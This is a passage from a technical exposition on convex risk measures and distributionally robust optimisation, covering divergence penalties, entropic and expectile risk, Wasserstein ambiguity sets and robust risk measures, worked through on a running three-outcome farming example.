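The lists on the right are worst-case distributions for average value at risk at levels 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The coherent measure is therefore the largest value given by any spectral measure in some set. Kusuoka proved this for atomless probability spaces, in which any event can be divided into less likely ones. For convex measures that are not coherent, each mixture also has a penalty.

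Therefore, if the average value at risk of X is at most that of Y at every level, X is no riskier than Y under every convex risk measure that depends only on the distribution.

The result can fail when there are few outcomes and their probabilities are unequal. In the running example, Value at Risk at level 0.2 is the larger of the losses in the first two outcomes. It is coherent and depends only on the distribution, yet it gives zero risk to a position that loses 1 in the third outcome and nothing elsewhere. Every average value at risk for this position is at least the expected loss of 0.2, so no set of mixtures can give zero. Föllmer and Weber also report that, on atomless spaces, average value at risk is the smallest convex measure of this kind that never falls below Value at Risk. The same example shows that this result can fail on other spaces.

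### One formula for divergence penalties

Relative entropy and the ceiling P/λ are both cases of a penalty that depends on the factor by which the adversary multiplies each probability:

α(Q) = E_P[φ(Q/P)] = sum over ω of P(ω) φ( Q(ω)/P(ω) ).

Here φ is a convex, lower semicontinuous function with φ(1) = 0 and φ(x) = ∞ for x < 0. Such a penalty is called a φ-divergence. It is zero at Q = P and, by Jensen's inequality, never negative.

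Choosing Q amounts to choosing a factor r for each outcome, and the only link between the outcomes is that the factors must average 1 under P. For any number t, this condition gives

E_Q[−X] − α(Q) = t + E_P[ r(−X − t) − φ(r) ] ≤ t + E_P[φ*(−X − t)],

where φ*(y) is the supremum of ry − φ(r) over all r ≥ 0. On the right-hand side the adversary picks the best factor for each outcome separately. Lowering t makes larger factors attractive, and raising it makes smaller ones attractive. At the right t the separate choices average 1, so they form a distribution and the inequality becomes an equality. Hence

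ρ(X) = inf over t of { t + E_P[φ*(−X − t)] }.

A search over a whole distribution has become a search over one number. Two known measures follow directly:

- For φ(s) = (s log s − s + 1)/θ, the conjugate is φ*(y) = (exp(θy) − 1)/θ. The best t makes E_P[exp(θ(−X − t))] equal to 1, so t is the entropic risk, and so is the value of the formula.
- If φ is 0 up to 1/λ and infinite above it, φ*(y) = y⁺/λ, and the formula is the one of Rockafellar and Uryasev.

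Ben-Tal and Teboulle (2007) derive the same family from utility theory in *An Old-New Concept of Convex Risk Measures*. Their optimized certainty equivalent, introduced in 1986, is the supremum over η of η + E_P[u(X − η)]. A person with an uncertain future income X takes a sure amount η now and values the remainder with the utility function u. With u(x) = −φ*(−x) and η = −t, the optimized certainty equivalent equals −ρ(X).

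*Cash-invariant hull representation of divergence preferences* (Černý, Ruf and Schweizer, 2026) extends the formula to unbounded payoffs and to every convex, lower semicontinuous φ. It also shows that a best t exists whenever φ is finite on both sides of 1. At λ = 1 this condition fails, because the adversary cannot raise any probability. The formula still gives the expected loss, but if the possible gains are unbounded, no t attains it, and it is only approached as t goes to minus infinity.

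Another of their results gives the penalty an economic meaning. If a bookmaker sells every bet at its expected payoff under Q, then α(Q) is the most by which someone who holds nothing can reduce their risk at no cost. In the running example with the entropic measure at θ = 0.5, the penalty for Q = (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) is 0.248. The best free bet pays about 1.27, 0.25 and −1.14 in the three outcomes, and its risk is −0.248. A large penalty thus means that this person would consider some bets at those odds very profitable.

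### Chi-square and the variance

The chi-square penalty grows with the square of the change in each factor. With the scaling

α(Q) = (1/2θ) E_P[(Q/P − 1)²],

it is closely related to the variance. If negative probabilities were allowed, the adversary's best factor would be

Q/P = 1 + θ(E_P[X] − X),

and completing the square shows that the risk would be exactly E_P[−X] + (θ/2) Var_P(X). For entropic risk this expression is only an approximation for small θ.

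The factors are nonnegative if no payoff exceeds the mean by more than 1/θ. In the running example the best payoff is 1.8 above the mean, so the variance formula is exact up to θ = 1/1.8, or about 0.56. At θ = 0.5 the worst-case distribution is (0.05, 0.33, 0.62) and the risk is 1.09. At θ = 1 the formula would require a probability of −0.4 for the first outcome. Probabilities cannot be negative, so the worst-case distribution is instead (0, 0.12, 0.88), which gives a risk of 2.06, while the variance formula gives 2.38.

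The difference arises because the variance formula is not monotone. At θ = 1, the holder of X could reduce the risk it measures by throwing away 1.6 in the good outcome. The resulting position (0.4, 0, −4) has a mean of −0.6 and a variance of 2.92, so its measured risk is 0.6 + 1.46 = 2.06. No other way of discarding money lowers the risk further. Černý and colleagues recall a general result of Maccheroni and co-authors that the chi-square measure with genuine probabilities equals the lowest variance-based risk the holder can reach by giving up payoffs. At θ = 2 the correction is larger, from 4.96 to 3.

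Papers scale this penalty differently. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) writes it as (E_P[(Q/P)²] − 1)/(2θ), which is equivalent because the factors Q/P average 1 under P. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) multiplies its chi-square divergence by λ and obtains a variance correction with coefficient 1/(2λ), so its divergence must include a factor of one half. The definition in the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) omits that factor and would give 1/(4λ).

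### The order of the arguments

Most divergences change when P and Q trade places. The survey avoids ambiguity by fixing the reference distribution as the second argument and listing the reversed versions under their own names. In the notation used here, with s = Q/P, the main cases are:

| Divergence | φ(s) | Written out | Can Q use outcomes with P = 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy | s log s − s + 1 | KL(Q,P) | no |
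| Likelihood, or Burg entropy | −log s + s − 1 | KL(P,Q) | yes |
| Pearson chi-square | (s − 1)² | sum of (Q − P)²/P | no |
| Neyman chi-square | (s − 1)²/s | sum of (Q − P)²/Q | yes |
| Total variation | ½\|s − 1\| | half the sum of \|Q − P\| | yes |

The last column depends on how fast φ grows. If φ(s)/s has a finite limit as s increases, probability on an outcome that P rules out costs a finite amount per unit. (Föllmer and Weber assume unlimited growth, which excludes these cases.)

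Reversing relative entropy changes the risk of X only slightly. At θ = 0.5, the penalty KL(Q,P)/θ gives a risk of 1.348, and KL(P,Q)/θ gives 1.387. But adding the fourth outcome from the earlier example, with a loss of 1,000 and probability 0 under P, leaves the entropic risk unchanged and raises the risk under the reversed penalty to about 986. A modeller who copies φ from a table that defines s as P/Q would therefore change how the risk measure treats outcomes with probability 0 under P, and might not notice in tests on ordinary losses.

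Total variation is easy to interpret because it is the amount of probability that the adversary moves. With a penalty of 5 per unit moved, the adversary gains by moving probability from the first outcome of X to the third, which adds 6 per unit to the expected loss, but not from the second, which adds only 4. The worst-case distribution is therefore (0, 0.3, 0.7), and the risk is 2.8 − 2.5 = 0.3. Any of these divergences can also be capped instead of penalized, in which case the cap defines an ambiguity set.

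### Utility-based shortfall risk

A supervisor may prefer to start from the losses that are tolerable. Let ℓ be an increasing, convex loss function and x₀ a threshold inside its range. A position is acceptable if E_P[ℓ(−X)] ≤ x₀, and utility-based shortfall risk is the capital needed to meet this condition. Theorem 10 of Föllmer and Schied gives its minimal penalty:

α(Q) = inf over c > 0 of (1/c) ( x₀ + E_P[ℓ*(cQ/P)] ),

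where ℓ*(z) is the supremum of zx − ℓ(x) over all x. Half of the proof takes one line. By the definition of ℓ*, the product of −X and cQ/P is at most ℓ(−X) + ℓ*(cQ/P), so every acceptable position satisfies

E_Q[−X] ≤ (1/c) ( E_P[ℓ(−X)] + E_P[ℓ*(cQ/P)] ) ≤ (1/c) ( x₀ + E_P[ℓ*(cQ/P)] ).

The harder half of the proof shows that acceptable positions come arbitrarily close to the best of these bounds. For ℓ(x) = exp(x) and x₀ = 1, the expression to minimize is KL(Q,P) + 1/c + log c − 1. Its minimum is at c = 1, where it equals the relative entropy KL(Q,P).

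The simplest loss function is ℓ(x) = x⁺, whose expectation is the average loss with gains counted as zero. Hattendorff used this average as a measure of risk in 1868. It is not translation invariant, but the least capital that keeps it within a threshold is. If the supervisor tolerates an average shortfall of 0.4, X needs capital of 2, because a shortfall of 2 then remains with probability 0.2. The penalty is 0.4 times the largest factor Q/P, so it grows as the adversary reweights more heavily, whereas average value at risk puts a fixed ceiling on the factor. Making the third outcome certain requires a factor of 5 and incurs a penalty of 2, so the risk of X is 4 − 2 = 2. The position that pays nothing has a risk of −0.4, since its holder could withdraw 0.4 and the position would still be acceptable.

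Föllmer and Weber identify the coherent cases. The loss function must be x₀ plus a multiple a of losses, minus a smaller or equal multiple b of gains, with b positive. These measures are called expectiles. Applying the penalty formula to this ℓ shows that the adversary may change the odds between any two outcomes by a factor of at most a/b, free of charge. With a/b = 3, the capital m for X balances three times the average shortfall against the average surplus:

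3 × 0.2 × (4 − m) = 0.5 × (m + 2) + 0.3 × m,

so m = 1. The adversary triples the weight of the third outcome relative to the other two, which gives (0.357, 0.214, 0.429).

Shortfall risk has an advantage over average value at risk when someone chooses between positions at random. At λ = 0.5, average value at risk is zero for both a sure payoff of 0 and a bet that loses 1 with probability 0.25 and otherwise gains 1, so both are just acceptable. If a fair coin decides between them, the result is a loss of 1 with probability 0.125, zero with probability 0.5 and a gain of 1 otherwise. The worst half of the outcomes now contains no gains to offset the loss, so the capital requirement is 0.25. This cannot happen under shortfall risk, because the expected loss of the random choice, measured by ℓ, is the average of the expected losses of the two positions. Weber proved conversely that, under mild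 conditions, a risk measure must have the shortfall form if randomizing between two acceptable positions always gives an acceptable one and randomizing between two unacceptable positions always gives an unacceptable one.

### Combining penalties

As in the example with two supervisors, the larger of two risk measures has the lower of their penalties at each Q. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* applies this idea to a decision-maker with several reference distributions, setting the penalty for Q to the divergence of Q from the nearest one. In the running example, adding (0.45, 0.3, 0.25) as a second reference distribution raises the entropic risk at θ = 0.5 from 1.348 to 1.677.

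Sharing has the opposite effect. Suppose two agents with measures ρ₁ and ρ₂ divide X into X₁ and X₂ so as to minimize ρ₁(X₁) + ρ₂(X₂). With this total as capital, the whole position is the sum of one that the first agent accepts and one that the second accepts. The largest expected loss of such a sum under Q is the sum of the separate largest losses, so the penalties add:

α(Q) = α₁(Q) + α₂(Q).

Föllmer and Schied proved this for a firm that hedges in a financial market, and the same argument works for two agents. At least one distribution must have a finite penalty for both agents. Otherwise they disagree so strongly about the odds that they can reduce their total risk without limit by betting against each other.

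For two entropic agents, adding the penalties means adding the values of 1/θ. If both have θ = 0.5, together they act like one agent with θ = 0.25, and the risk of X falls from 1.348 to 0.548. If two agents use average value at risk at levels 0.4 and 0.8, the adversary can choose only distributions that respect both ceilings. Their combined risk measure is average value at risk at level 0.8, which is 0.25 for X, and the agent with the higher level can take the whole position.

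An entropic agent with θ = 0.5 can share risk with an agent who uses average value at risk at level 0.4. The adversary is subject to the entropic penalty and cannot raise the probability of the third outcome above 0.5, so the worst-case distribution is (0.190, 0.310, 0.500) and the total risk is 1.051. The resulting contract is ordinary insurance with a deductible, in which the entropic agent keeps (2, 0, −1.77) and the other agent covers the remaining loss of 2.23 in the third outcome for a premium of at least 1.12.

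For the undivided position X = (2, 0, −4) with P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Penalty for Q | Worst-case distribution | Risk | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average value at risk, λ = 0.4 | 0 if Q ≤ 2.5P, otherwise ∞ | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 2 | yes |
| Half expected loss, half average value at risk at 0.4 | 0 if 0.5P ≤ Q ≤ 1.75P, otherwise ∞ | (0.25, 0.4, 0.35) | 0.9 | yes |
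| Entropic, θ = 0.5 | KL(Q,P)/θ | (0.094, 0.153, 0.753) | 1.348 | no |
| Reversed relative entropy, θ = 0.5 | KL(P,Q)/θ | (0.152, 0.132, 0.716) | 1.387 | no |
| Chi-square, θ = 0.5 | (1/2θ) × sum of (Q − P)²/P | (0.05, 0.33, 0.62) | 1.09 | no |
| Total variation, price 5 | 2.5 × sum of \|Q − P\| | (0, 0.3, 0.7) | 0.3 | no |
| Average shortfall of at most 0.4 | 0.4 × largest Q/P | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | no |
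| Expectile, a/b = 3 | 0 if no odds change by more than a factor of 3, otherwise ∞ | (0.357, 0.214, 0.429) | 1 | yes |

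## Distributionally robust optimisation as a special case and a relative

Up to this point the position X has been fixed. Usually someone has to choose among positions, as a farmer does when deciding what to plant. Let X_x be the position that results from decision x. Distributionally robust optimization, or DRO, chooses the decision whose worst expected loss is smallest:

min over x of sup over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[−X_x].

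The ambiguity set 𝒬 contains the distributions that the adversary may use. If it contains only P, the problem is to minimize the expected loss under P. If it contains every distribution on Ω, the problem is to minimize the largest loss.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* traces the approach to Scarf's 1958 study of a newspaper vendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. Sets of distributions defined by fixing a few averages in this way are called moment sets, and some familiar inequalities give worst cases over them. Chebyshev's inequality, for instance, shows that a quantity with a known mean and variance lies at least k standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 1/k², for k of at least 1. The worst-case distribution puts probability 1/(2k²) at each of the two points k standard deviations from the mean and the rest at the mean. For two standard deviations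 the worst-case probability is 25 per cent, compared with 4.6 per cent for a normal distribution. A moment set thus includes distributions that a good record of past demand would rule out, so later work has often used sets of distributions close to a reference distribution P.

### The order of moves

In the DRO problem, the decision-maker moves first and the adversary chooses Q knowing the decision. This order can affect the expected loss. Suppose someone must bet on heads or tails, to win or lose 1, and the adversary may give the coin any bias. Once the person picks a side, the adversary can make it certain to lose, so the worst expected loss is 1. If the adversary had to fix the bias first, the person would back the likelier side, so the adversary could do no better than a fair coin, with an expected loss of 0.

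Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the worst loss in the original order is at least as large as in the reversed one. In the example, the two values are equal if the person may divide the stake, because betting half on each side neither wins nor loses. By a minimax theorem, the two values agree on a finite outcome space if the decisions form a convex set, the loss in each outcome is a convex function of the decision, and the ambiguity set is convex and closed. The same conditions on the decisions and losses suffice if the ambiguity set is replaced by a convex, lower semicontinuous penalty on the adversary's choice of distribution.

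When the min-max and max-min values agree, the adversary can announce some distribution Q* in advance and the decision-maker still can't get an expected loss below that value. A robust decision is then also a best reply to Q*, so someone who believed Q* could make the same choice. They could also choose differently, because several decisions may be equally good under Q*. If Q* is a fair coin, for example, every division of the stake between heads and tails has an expected loss of 0, including divisions that would have a positive expected loss if the coin were biased.

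### Ambiguity sets and coherent measures

For any non-empty set 𝒬, the worst expected loss

ρ(X) = sup over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[−X]

is a coherent risk measure. It corresponds to a penalty of 0 on 𝒬 and infinity elsewhere, so the representation theorem makes it a convex risk measure, and it scales with the position because every expected loss does. Conversely, every coherent measure on a finite space has this form, because its minimal penalty takes only the values 0 and infinity.

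Solving a DRO problem therefore means minimizing a coherent risk measure over the available positions. Replacing the ambiguity set with a penalty extends the method to all convex risk measures. Gonzales and colleagues similarly interpret equilibria in which each player guards against the others.

The set 𝒬 need not be convex or closed, because adding mixtures and limits of its members leaves the supremum unchanged. But mixtures do affect whether it helps to learn the distribution before choosing. If the coin is certain to land heads or certain to land tails, someone who learns which side it will be before choosing wins 1, while someone who must choose first can guarantee no more than 0. This gap disappears only when the set also contains the biases in between.

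The equivalence also assumes that the ambiguity set is the same for every decision. A flood barrier changes the probability of a flood as well as the damage, so two plans with identical payoffs in every outcome could have different worst-case expectations, which no single risk measure on positions can represent.

### A penalty or a fixed budget

Entropic risk charges the adversary KL(Q,P)/θ for using Q. One can instead give the adversary a budget r of relative entropy to spend freely. The allowed distributions form a relative-entropy ball around P, and the worst expected loss over it is

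V_r(X) = max{ E_Q[−X] : KL(Q,P) ≤ r }.

A Lagrange multiplier connects the two. Write ρ_θ for entropic risk with risk aversion θ. For any Q in the ball and any θ > 0,

E_Q[−X] ≤ E_Q[−X] + (r − KL(Q,P))/θ ≤ r/θ + ρ_θ(X).

The first step holds because Q stays within the budget, and the second is the dual representation of entropic risk. Both become equalities when Q is the entropic worst case for θ and uses exactly the budget r. More generally,

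V_r(X) = inf over θ > 0 of { r/θ + ρ_θ(X) }.

The multiplier 1/θ is the rate at which the worst expected loss rises with the budget.

In the running example, P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), X = (2, 0, −4), and the entropic worst case at θ = 0.5 is (0.094, 0.153, 0.753). Its relative entropy is 0.739, so it is also the worst case in the relative-entropy ball of that radius. The risk is 1.348 with the penalty and 2.826 with the ball constraint. The difference is the penalty, 0.739/0.5 = 1.478, which is subtracted only in the first case. The constraint's multiplier is 2, so increasing the radius by 0.01 would add about 0.02 to the worst expected loss.

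The two rules respond differently to the size of the position:

| Position | Entropic risk, θ = 0.5 | Probability of third outcome | Worst case in ball, r = 0.739 | Probability of third outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½X | 0.274 | 0.474 | 1.413 | 0.753 |
| X | 1.348 | 0.753 | 2.826 | 0.753 |
| 2X | 4.847 | 0.967 | 5.651 | 0.753 |
| 4X | 12.782 | 0.999 | 11.303 | 0.753 |

Scaling the position does not change which distribution in the ball is worst, so doubling the position doubles the value. The same is true of any fixed ambiguity set, whatever its shape, so no such set can reproduce entropic risk for every position. A set that gave X its entropic risk of 1.348 would give 2X a risk of 2.695, but the entropic risk of 2X is 4.847. A ball can match entropic risk for one position at a time, but its radius has to change with the position, from 0.200 for X to 0.555 for 2X.

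For small positions the budget is the stricter rule. A hundredth of X requires capital of 0.028 under the ball, while entropic risk would let the holder withdraw 0.002. The approximation of entropic risk by the variance explains why. Inserting it in the formula for V_r and choosing the best θ gives, for a small radius,

V_r(X) ≈ E_P[−X] + √(2r Var_P(X)).

A budget adds a term proportional to the standard deviation, which halves when the position halves, whereas a penalty adds a term proportional to the variance, which falls to a quarter. At r = 0.01 the approximation gives 0.121 for X, and the exact value is 0.128. A budget of log 5, or about 1.609, is enough for the adversary to make the third outcome certain. The worst expected loss is then 4, and a larger budget doesn't increase it.

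Despite these numbers, the two forms can give the same decision in a single DRO problem. Minimizing V_r(X_x) over decisions means minimizing r/θ + ρ_θ(X_x) over x and θ together, so if the minimum is reached at some finite θ, the best decision under the budget also minimizes entropic risk for that θ. The forms differ when the stakes change. If every payoff doubles, the matching θ halves and the decision under the budget stays the same, while someone who keeps θ fixed becomes more cautious. Unlike θ, the radius does not depend on the units of the payoffs. It still has to be chosen, and when P is an estimate, the amount of data is the natural guide.

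The same argument works for other divergences. If the penalty is a φ-divergence, the worst case under a budget is the infimum of

t + r/θ + (1/θ) E_P[φ*(θ(−X − t))]

over t and θ > 0. The search has one more unknown than the corresponding formula for a penalty.

### Entropic value at risk

Ahmadi-Javid introduced the worst case over a relative-entropy ball as a risk measure in its own right, with a radius that depends on a probability level λ between 0 and 1. Entropic value at risk is

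EVaR_λ(X) = max{ E_Q[−X] : KL(Q,P) ≤ log(1/λ) } = inf over θ > 0 of { ρ_θ(X) + (1/θ) log(1/λ) }.

It is coherent, since the ball is a fixed set. The radius of 0.739 corresponds to λ = 0.478.

The name refers to a bound on ordinary Value at Risk. For any loss level a and any θ > 0, the probability of losing at least a satisfies Chernoff's inequality,

P[−X ≥ a] ≤ E_P[exp(θ(−X − a))].

The right-hand side equals λ when a = ρ_θ(X) + (1/θ) log(1/λ). Holding capital a therefore keeps the probability of a loss to at most λ, so Value at Risk at level λ is at most a. Entropic value at risk is the smallest bound this argument yields.

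Entropic value at risk is also at least as large as average value at risk. Average value at risk limits the adversary to distributions Q with Q ≤ P/λ. For any such Q, log(Q/P) is at most log(1/λ) in every outcome. Its average under Q, which is the relative entropy, is then also at most log(1/λ), so Q lies in the ball. For X at λ = 0.4, value at risk is 0, average value at risk is 2, entropic value at risk is 3.154 and the largest loss is 4. Entropic value at risk is much larger than average value at risk here because the ceiling P/λ limits the third outcome's probability to 0.5, while the ball sets no separate limit on any single outcome.

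A fixed budget also gives the insurer in the earlier example what entropic risk could not. Entropic risk at θ = 0.5 required capital of 1,348 for a thousand independent copies of X. With a total budget of 0.739 for the joint distribution, the adversary has to spread it over all the copies. Entropic risks of independent positions add up, so the worst case is the minimum over θ of

1000 ρ_θ(X) + 0.739/θ.

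This comes to about −112, reached near θ = 0.017, so the insurer could withdraw 112. A single copy needs capital of 2.826. The calculation is also quick because it requires only the entropic risk of one copy, whereas average value at risk would require the distribution of the total.

### Moving probability between outcomes

A relative-entropy ball of any radius excludes distributions that give positive probability to an outcome with probability 0 under P, but a total variation ball includes some of them if the modeller allows it. In the running example, with a total variation radius of 0.2, the adversary moves 0.2 of the probability from the first outcome to the third, and the worst expected loss is 1. If we again add a fourth outcome with probability 0 under P and a loss of 1,000, the adversary moves the 0.2 there instead, and the worst expected loss rises to 200.2.

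Many papers rule out such moves. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, the worst case over the restricted ball of radius r is a weighted average of the largest loss possible under P, with weight r, and the average value at risk at level 1 − r, with weight 1 − r. In the example this gives 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1. Neither version accounts for whether the missing outcome resembles anything that has happened before, so a drought slightly worse than any on record is treated the same as the complete destruction of the farm.

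Wasserstein balls make the adversary pay for distance. Let c(i,j) be the cost of moving one unit of probability from outcome i to outcome j, with c(i,i) = 0, and let L(j) be the loss in outcome j. The adversary chooses amounts γ(i,j) ≥ 0 to move, and solves a finite linear program:

maximize the sum over i and j of γ(i,j)L(j), subject to

- for each i, the amounts γ(i,j) add up to P(i);
- the sum over i and j of c(i,j)γ(i,j) is at most r.

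The new probability of outcome j is the total probability mass that arrives there. The adversary may rearrange the mass of P at a total cost of at most r. If the cost of moving a unit of mass is the distance moved raised to the power p, the p-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the p-th root of the minimum total cost of turning one into the other.

Suppose that the outcomes of the running example, a wet summer, a dry summer and a drought, are at 0, 1 and 2 on a scale of severity. Add a severe drought at 3, which has probability 0 under P and brings a loss of 10. Moving probability uses up budget equal to the amount moved times the distance along the scale. Moving it from drought to severe drought raises the expected loss by 6 per unit of budget. The best moves from a dry summer and a wet summer also go to severe drought, and they raise the expected loss by 5 and 4 per unit.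 With a budget of 0.1, the adversary therefore moves half of the drought's probability to severe drought. The worst-case distribution is (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1), and the expected loss rises from −0.2 to 0.4.

Linear programming duality turns the adversary's problem into a search for a single number κ, the price of transport:

min over κ ≥ 0 of { κr + sum over i of P(i) max over j of [ L(j) − κc(i,j) ] }.

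At κ = 6 the adversary is indifferent between leaving the drought as it is and making it severe. The formula gives 0.6 − 1 + 0 + 0.8 = 0.4, as before.

The sum over i, without the term κr, is the value when the adversary has no limit on transport but is penalised at a fixed rate κ. It is a convex risk measure whose penalty is κ times the minimum transport cost from P to Q. Like other penalties, this one does not scale with the position, so doubling the position need not double the risk. With κ = 7 and one unit of the position, the adversary leaves P unchanged and the risk is −0.2. With two units, every loss doubles but κ does not, so the adversary gains by moving probability from all three summers, and the risk is 3.9.

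The inner maximum is taken separately for each original outcome. If P gives weight 1/n to each of n recorded observations, and any point in space is a possible outcome, the adversary looks for a point near each observation where the loss is larger. The adversary may split the weight of some observations between two points to use up the budget exactly. In machine learning, an adversarial example is an input altered slightly to mislead a model, and the survey relates DRO to training models on such inputs.

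Van Zyl (2025), in *Distributionally robust Expected Shortfall for convex payoffs*, works out where the observations move when the cost of moving them is κ/2 times the squared distance. If the loss is a straight line with slope m, each observation moves by m/κ, and the loss minus the cost rises by m²/(2κ). A convex loss is the maximum of straight lines, and each line rises by the amount for its slope. The seller of a call option loses nothing below the strike price and one unit for every unit above it, so the effect is the same as lowering the strike by 1/(2κ).

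When the cost is the distance itself, the worst expected loss over a ball of radius r is at most the expected loss under P plus r times the steepest slope of the loss. In the drought example the steepest slope is 6, and this bound is exact up to r = 0.2, when all of the drought's probability has moved. At r = 1 the bound is 5.8 but the true value is 4.8, because the remaining moves raise the expected loss by less per unit of distance.

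In portfolio selection, a larger Wasserstein radius favours diversification. Liu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust distortion riskmetrics under Wasserstein ambiguity*, start from a Wasserstein ball around the joint distribution of asset returns. They use an earlier result that the distribution of the portfolio's loss then ranges over a one-dimensional Wasserstein ball, whose radius is the original one multiplied by a norm of the portfolio weights. If the distance between returns is Euclidean, this norm is 1 for a portfolio with everything in one asset and 1/√n for an equal split among n assets. As the radius grows, this factor outweighs the differences between assets under the reference distribution. Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2012) proved that in the limit the best portfolio divides the money equally, a rule many investors already follow.

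The modeller has to choose the distance, and the results can depend heavily on that choice. If the loss grows faster than the transport cost, as with a quadratic loss and a cost equal to distance, the adversary can move a tiny probability very far away, and the worst case is infinite for every positive radius. A relative-entropy ball requires no distance but assumes that P already includes everything that could happen. For a farmer whose records contain no severe drought, it is probably better to rely on a rough scale of severity than on that assumption.

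### Risk measures evaluated at their worst

Standard DRO minimizes an expected loss, so a decision-maker who knew the true distribution would be risk-neutral. A risk-averse decision-maker who also doubts P can take a risk measure that depends on the reference distribution and maximize it over a set of reference distributions. Suppose the probabilities in the running example may differ from P by up to 0.05 in total variation. The worst expected loss rises from −0.2 to 0.1. Average value at risk at level 0.4 rises from 2 to 2.5, because the adversary first moves 0.05 of probability to the third outcome and then multiplies that outcome's probability by 2.5.

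A supremum of coherent measures is coherent, and a supremum of convex ones is convex, as long as it is finite. The robust version therefore has a dual representation of its own, in which one adversary does both jobs. For the large family of measures that come from minimizing over a single number t, a minimax theorem also keeps the computation manageable. Average value at risk belongs to this family, and for a convex set of reference distributions P′ its worst value is

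min over t of { t + (1/λ) sup over P′ of E_P′[(−X − t)⁺] }.

The inner problem is an ordinary worst-case expectation. Van Zyl combines this with the transport dual, so finding the worst average value at risk over a ball with quadratic cost requires searching over only t and κ.

One of van Zyl's examples has a loss that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The adversary leaves the smaller losses alone and shifts the worst fraction λ of the distribution upwards by √(2r/λ). With λ = 0.05 and a budget of r = 0.001, the shift is 0.2, and average value at risk rises from 0.975 to 1.175. The same budget would raise the expected loss by only 0.045. For a call option whose strike lies below the relevant quantile, the increase is again √(2r/λ), whatever the strike. (The paper's final comparison adds the gap between quantile and strike a second time.)

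Another approach keeps P and treats the payoffs as uncertain. Righi (2024), in *A note on robust convex risk measures*, studies errors Z whose size, the p-th root of E_P[|Z|^p], is at most ε. For a fixed Q, Hölder's inequality shows that such errors can raise the expected loss by at most ε times the q-norm of the ratio Q/P, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and that some error achieves this. The worst-case risk is therefore

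sup over Q of { E_Q[−X] − α(Q) + ε‖Q/P‖_q }.

Uncertainty about payoffs reduces the adversary's penalty, and reduces it more for distributions further from P. If the risk measure depends only on the distribution of payoffs and the space is atomless, the p-Wasserstein ball of radius ε gives the same worst case. The atomless condition excludes the running example, where an adversary who changes payoffs cannot split an outcome in two.

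Righi also gives a closed form, the original risk plus ε times the largest norm among the worst-case distributions for X. For average value at risk and p = 2, the norm is 1/√λ. This agrees with van Zyl's result, since a budget of r for half the squared distance corresponds to ε = √(2r). The closed form is correct for all spectral measures, but the theorem states it for every finite convex measure that depends only on the position's distribution, which is too general. One counterexample is the measure that takes the larger of the expected loss and the average value at risk (at level 0.4) minus 1. A position that pays nothing has zero risk, and its only worst-case distribution is P, whose norm is 1, so for p = 1 and ε = 1 the closed form gives 1. But a position that loses 2.5 with probability 0.4, and nothing otherwise, is within the permitted distance, and its risk is 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. The closed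 form fails because the worst-case Q can change when the errors are large, which the supremum formula allows for.

The set of candidates for the true position can also take other forms, and *Dual Representation of Robust Risk Measures and Uncertainty Sets* gives conditions under which the worst-case measure stays convex. One sufficient condition is that every candidate for a blend of X and Y pays at least as much as some blend of a candidate for X and a candidate for Y. The paper also explains why blending often increases uncertainty instead. A lender may know the exact default probability of each of two loans but not how often they default together, so the blend is uncertain even though neither loan is on its own.

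This kind of uncertainty need not undo the benefit of diversification. In the earlier example, each of the two loans of size 1 has a default probability of 4 per cent and an average value at risk of 0.8 at the 5 per cent level. If the lender puts half the money into each, average value at risk is highest when they always default together, and it is then 0.8 again. Any convex measure that depends only on the distribution of payoffs behaves this way, because its convexity applies to each possible joint distribution separately.

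When several kinds of information define the set, the difficulty is often keeping it convex. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions or Quantiles?*, point out that a loss can be described by the probability of each value or by its quantile function, which gives the loss at each rank from best to worst. Averaging two losses gives different results under the two descriptions. One loss might be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and another 2 with probability 0.2 and −0.5 otherwise. Both have mean 0 and variance 1. Mixing their probabilities equally preserves the mean and variance, but averaging their quantiles reduces the variance to 0.75. The set of losses with a given mean and variance is therefore convex in probabilities but not in quantiles.

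Wasserstein balls in one dimension are convex in both descriptions, but quantiles make the distance easy to calculate because the optimal way to move probability along a line keeps it in order. Lower limits on average value at risk are also convex in both, but upper limits are generally convex only in quantiles. Gao and colleagues choose whichever description makes the whole set convex, then derive the worst case from the optimality conditions. In one application, the reference distribution of returns is normal, and the adversary can choose any distribution within a given relative entropy of it that leaves the mean returns unchanged. The worst average value at risk of any portfolio is then its expected loss plus a multiple of its standard deviation. The multiple is the same for every portfolio, so it only has to be calculated once.

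Liu and colleagues extend the analysis to measures that are not convex, including Value at Risk. A common shortcut replaces Value at Risk with average value at risk, the smallest convex measure of its kind above it, and they determine when this leaves the worst case unchanged. Both outcomes occur for the uniform loss with λ = 0.05. In a 1-Wasserstein ball of radius 0.005, the worst value is 1.075 for both measures. With a radius of 0.0002, Value at Risk can rise only from 0.95 to 0.97, while the worst average value at risk is 0.979, so a bank that used the shortcut would hold slightly too much capital.

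Righi and Targino (2026), in *Robust risk measures*, argue against using a worst case at all, because it treats every model error as equally catastrophic and is too sensitive to the radius. They instead average the risk over nearby positions, giving closer ones more weight. Under suitable conditions the result is still a convex risk measure, and for many measures it levels off as the radius grows instead of increasing without limit.

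Suppose the third payoff of X might be 1 higher or 1 lower, with weight one quarter on each error and one half on the original position. At θ = 0.5 the average entropic risk is 1.371, compared with 1.348 for X alone and 2.143 in the worst case. Averaging is far less conservative than taking the worst case, but it requires weights for the errors, and someone who chose the worst-case approach because they lacked reliable probabilities may have no basis for choosing those weights. If the measure is the expected loss, symmetric errors cancel, and the average stays at −0.2 however large they are.

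## Estimating and optimising the worst case from samples

The reference distribution P, taken as given so far, is usually estimated from data, such as a farmer's records of n past summers. Giving each record weight 1/n defines the empirical distribution P̂, and replacing P with P̂ in the risk formula gives the plug-in estimate. On average, this estimate is correct for an expected loss but too low for entropic risk and related risk measures, and choosing the decision that minimizes it makes the error worse.

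### Why the plug-in estimate is too low

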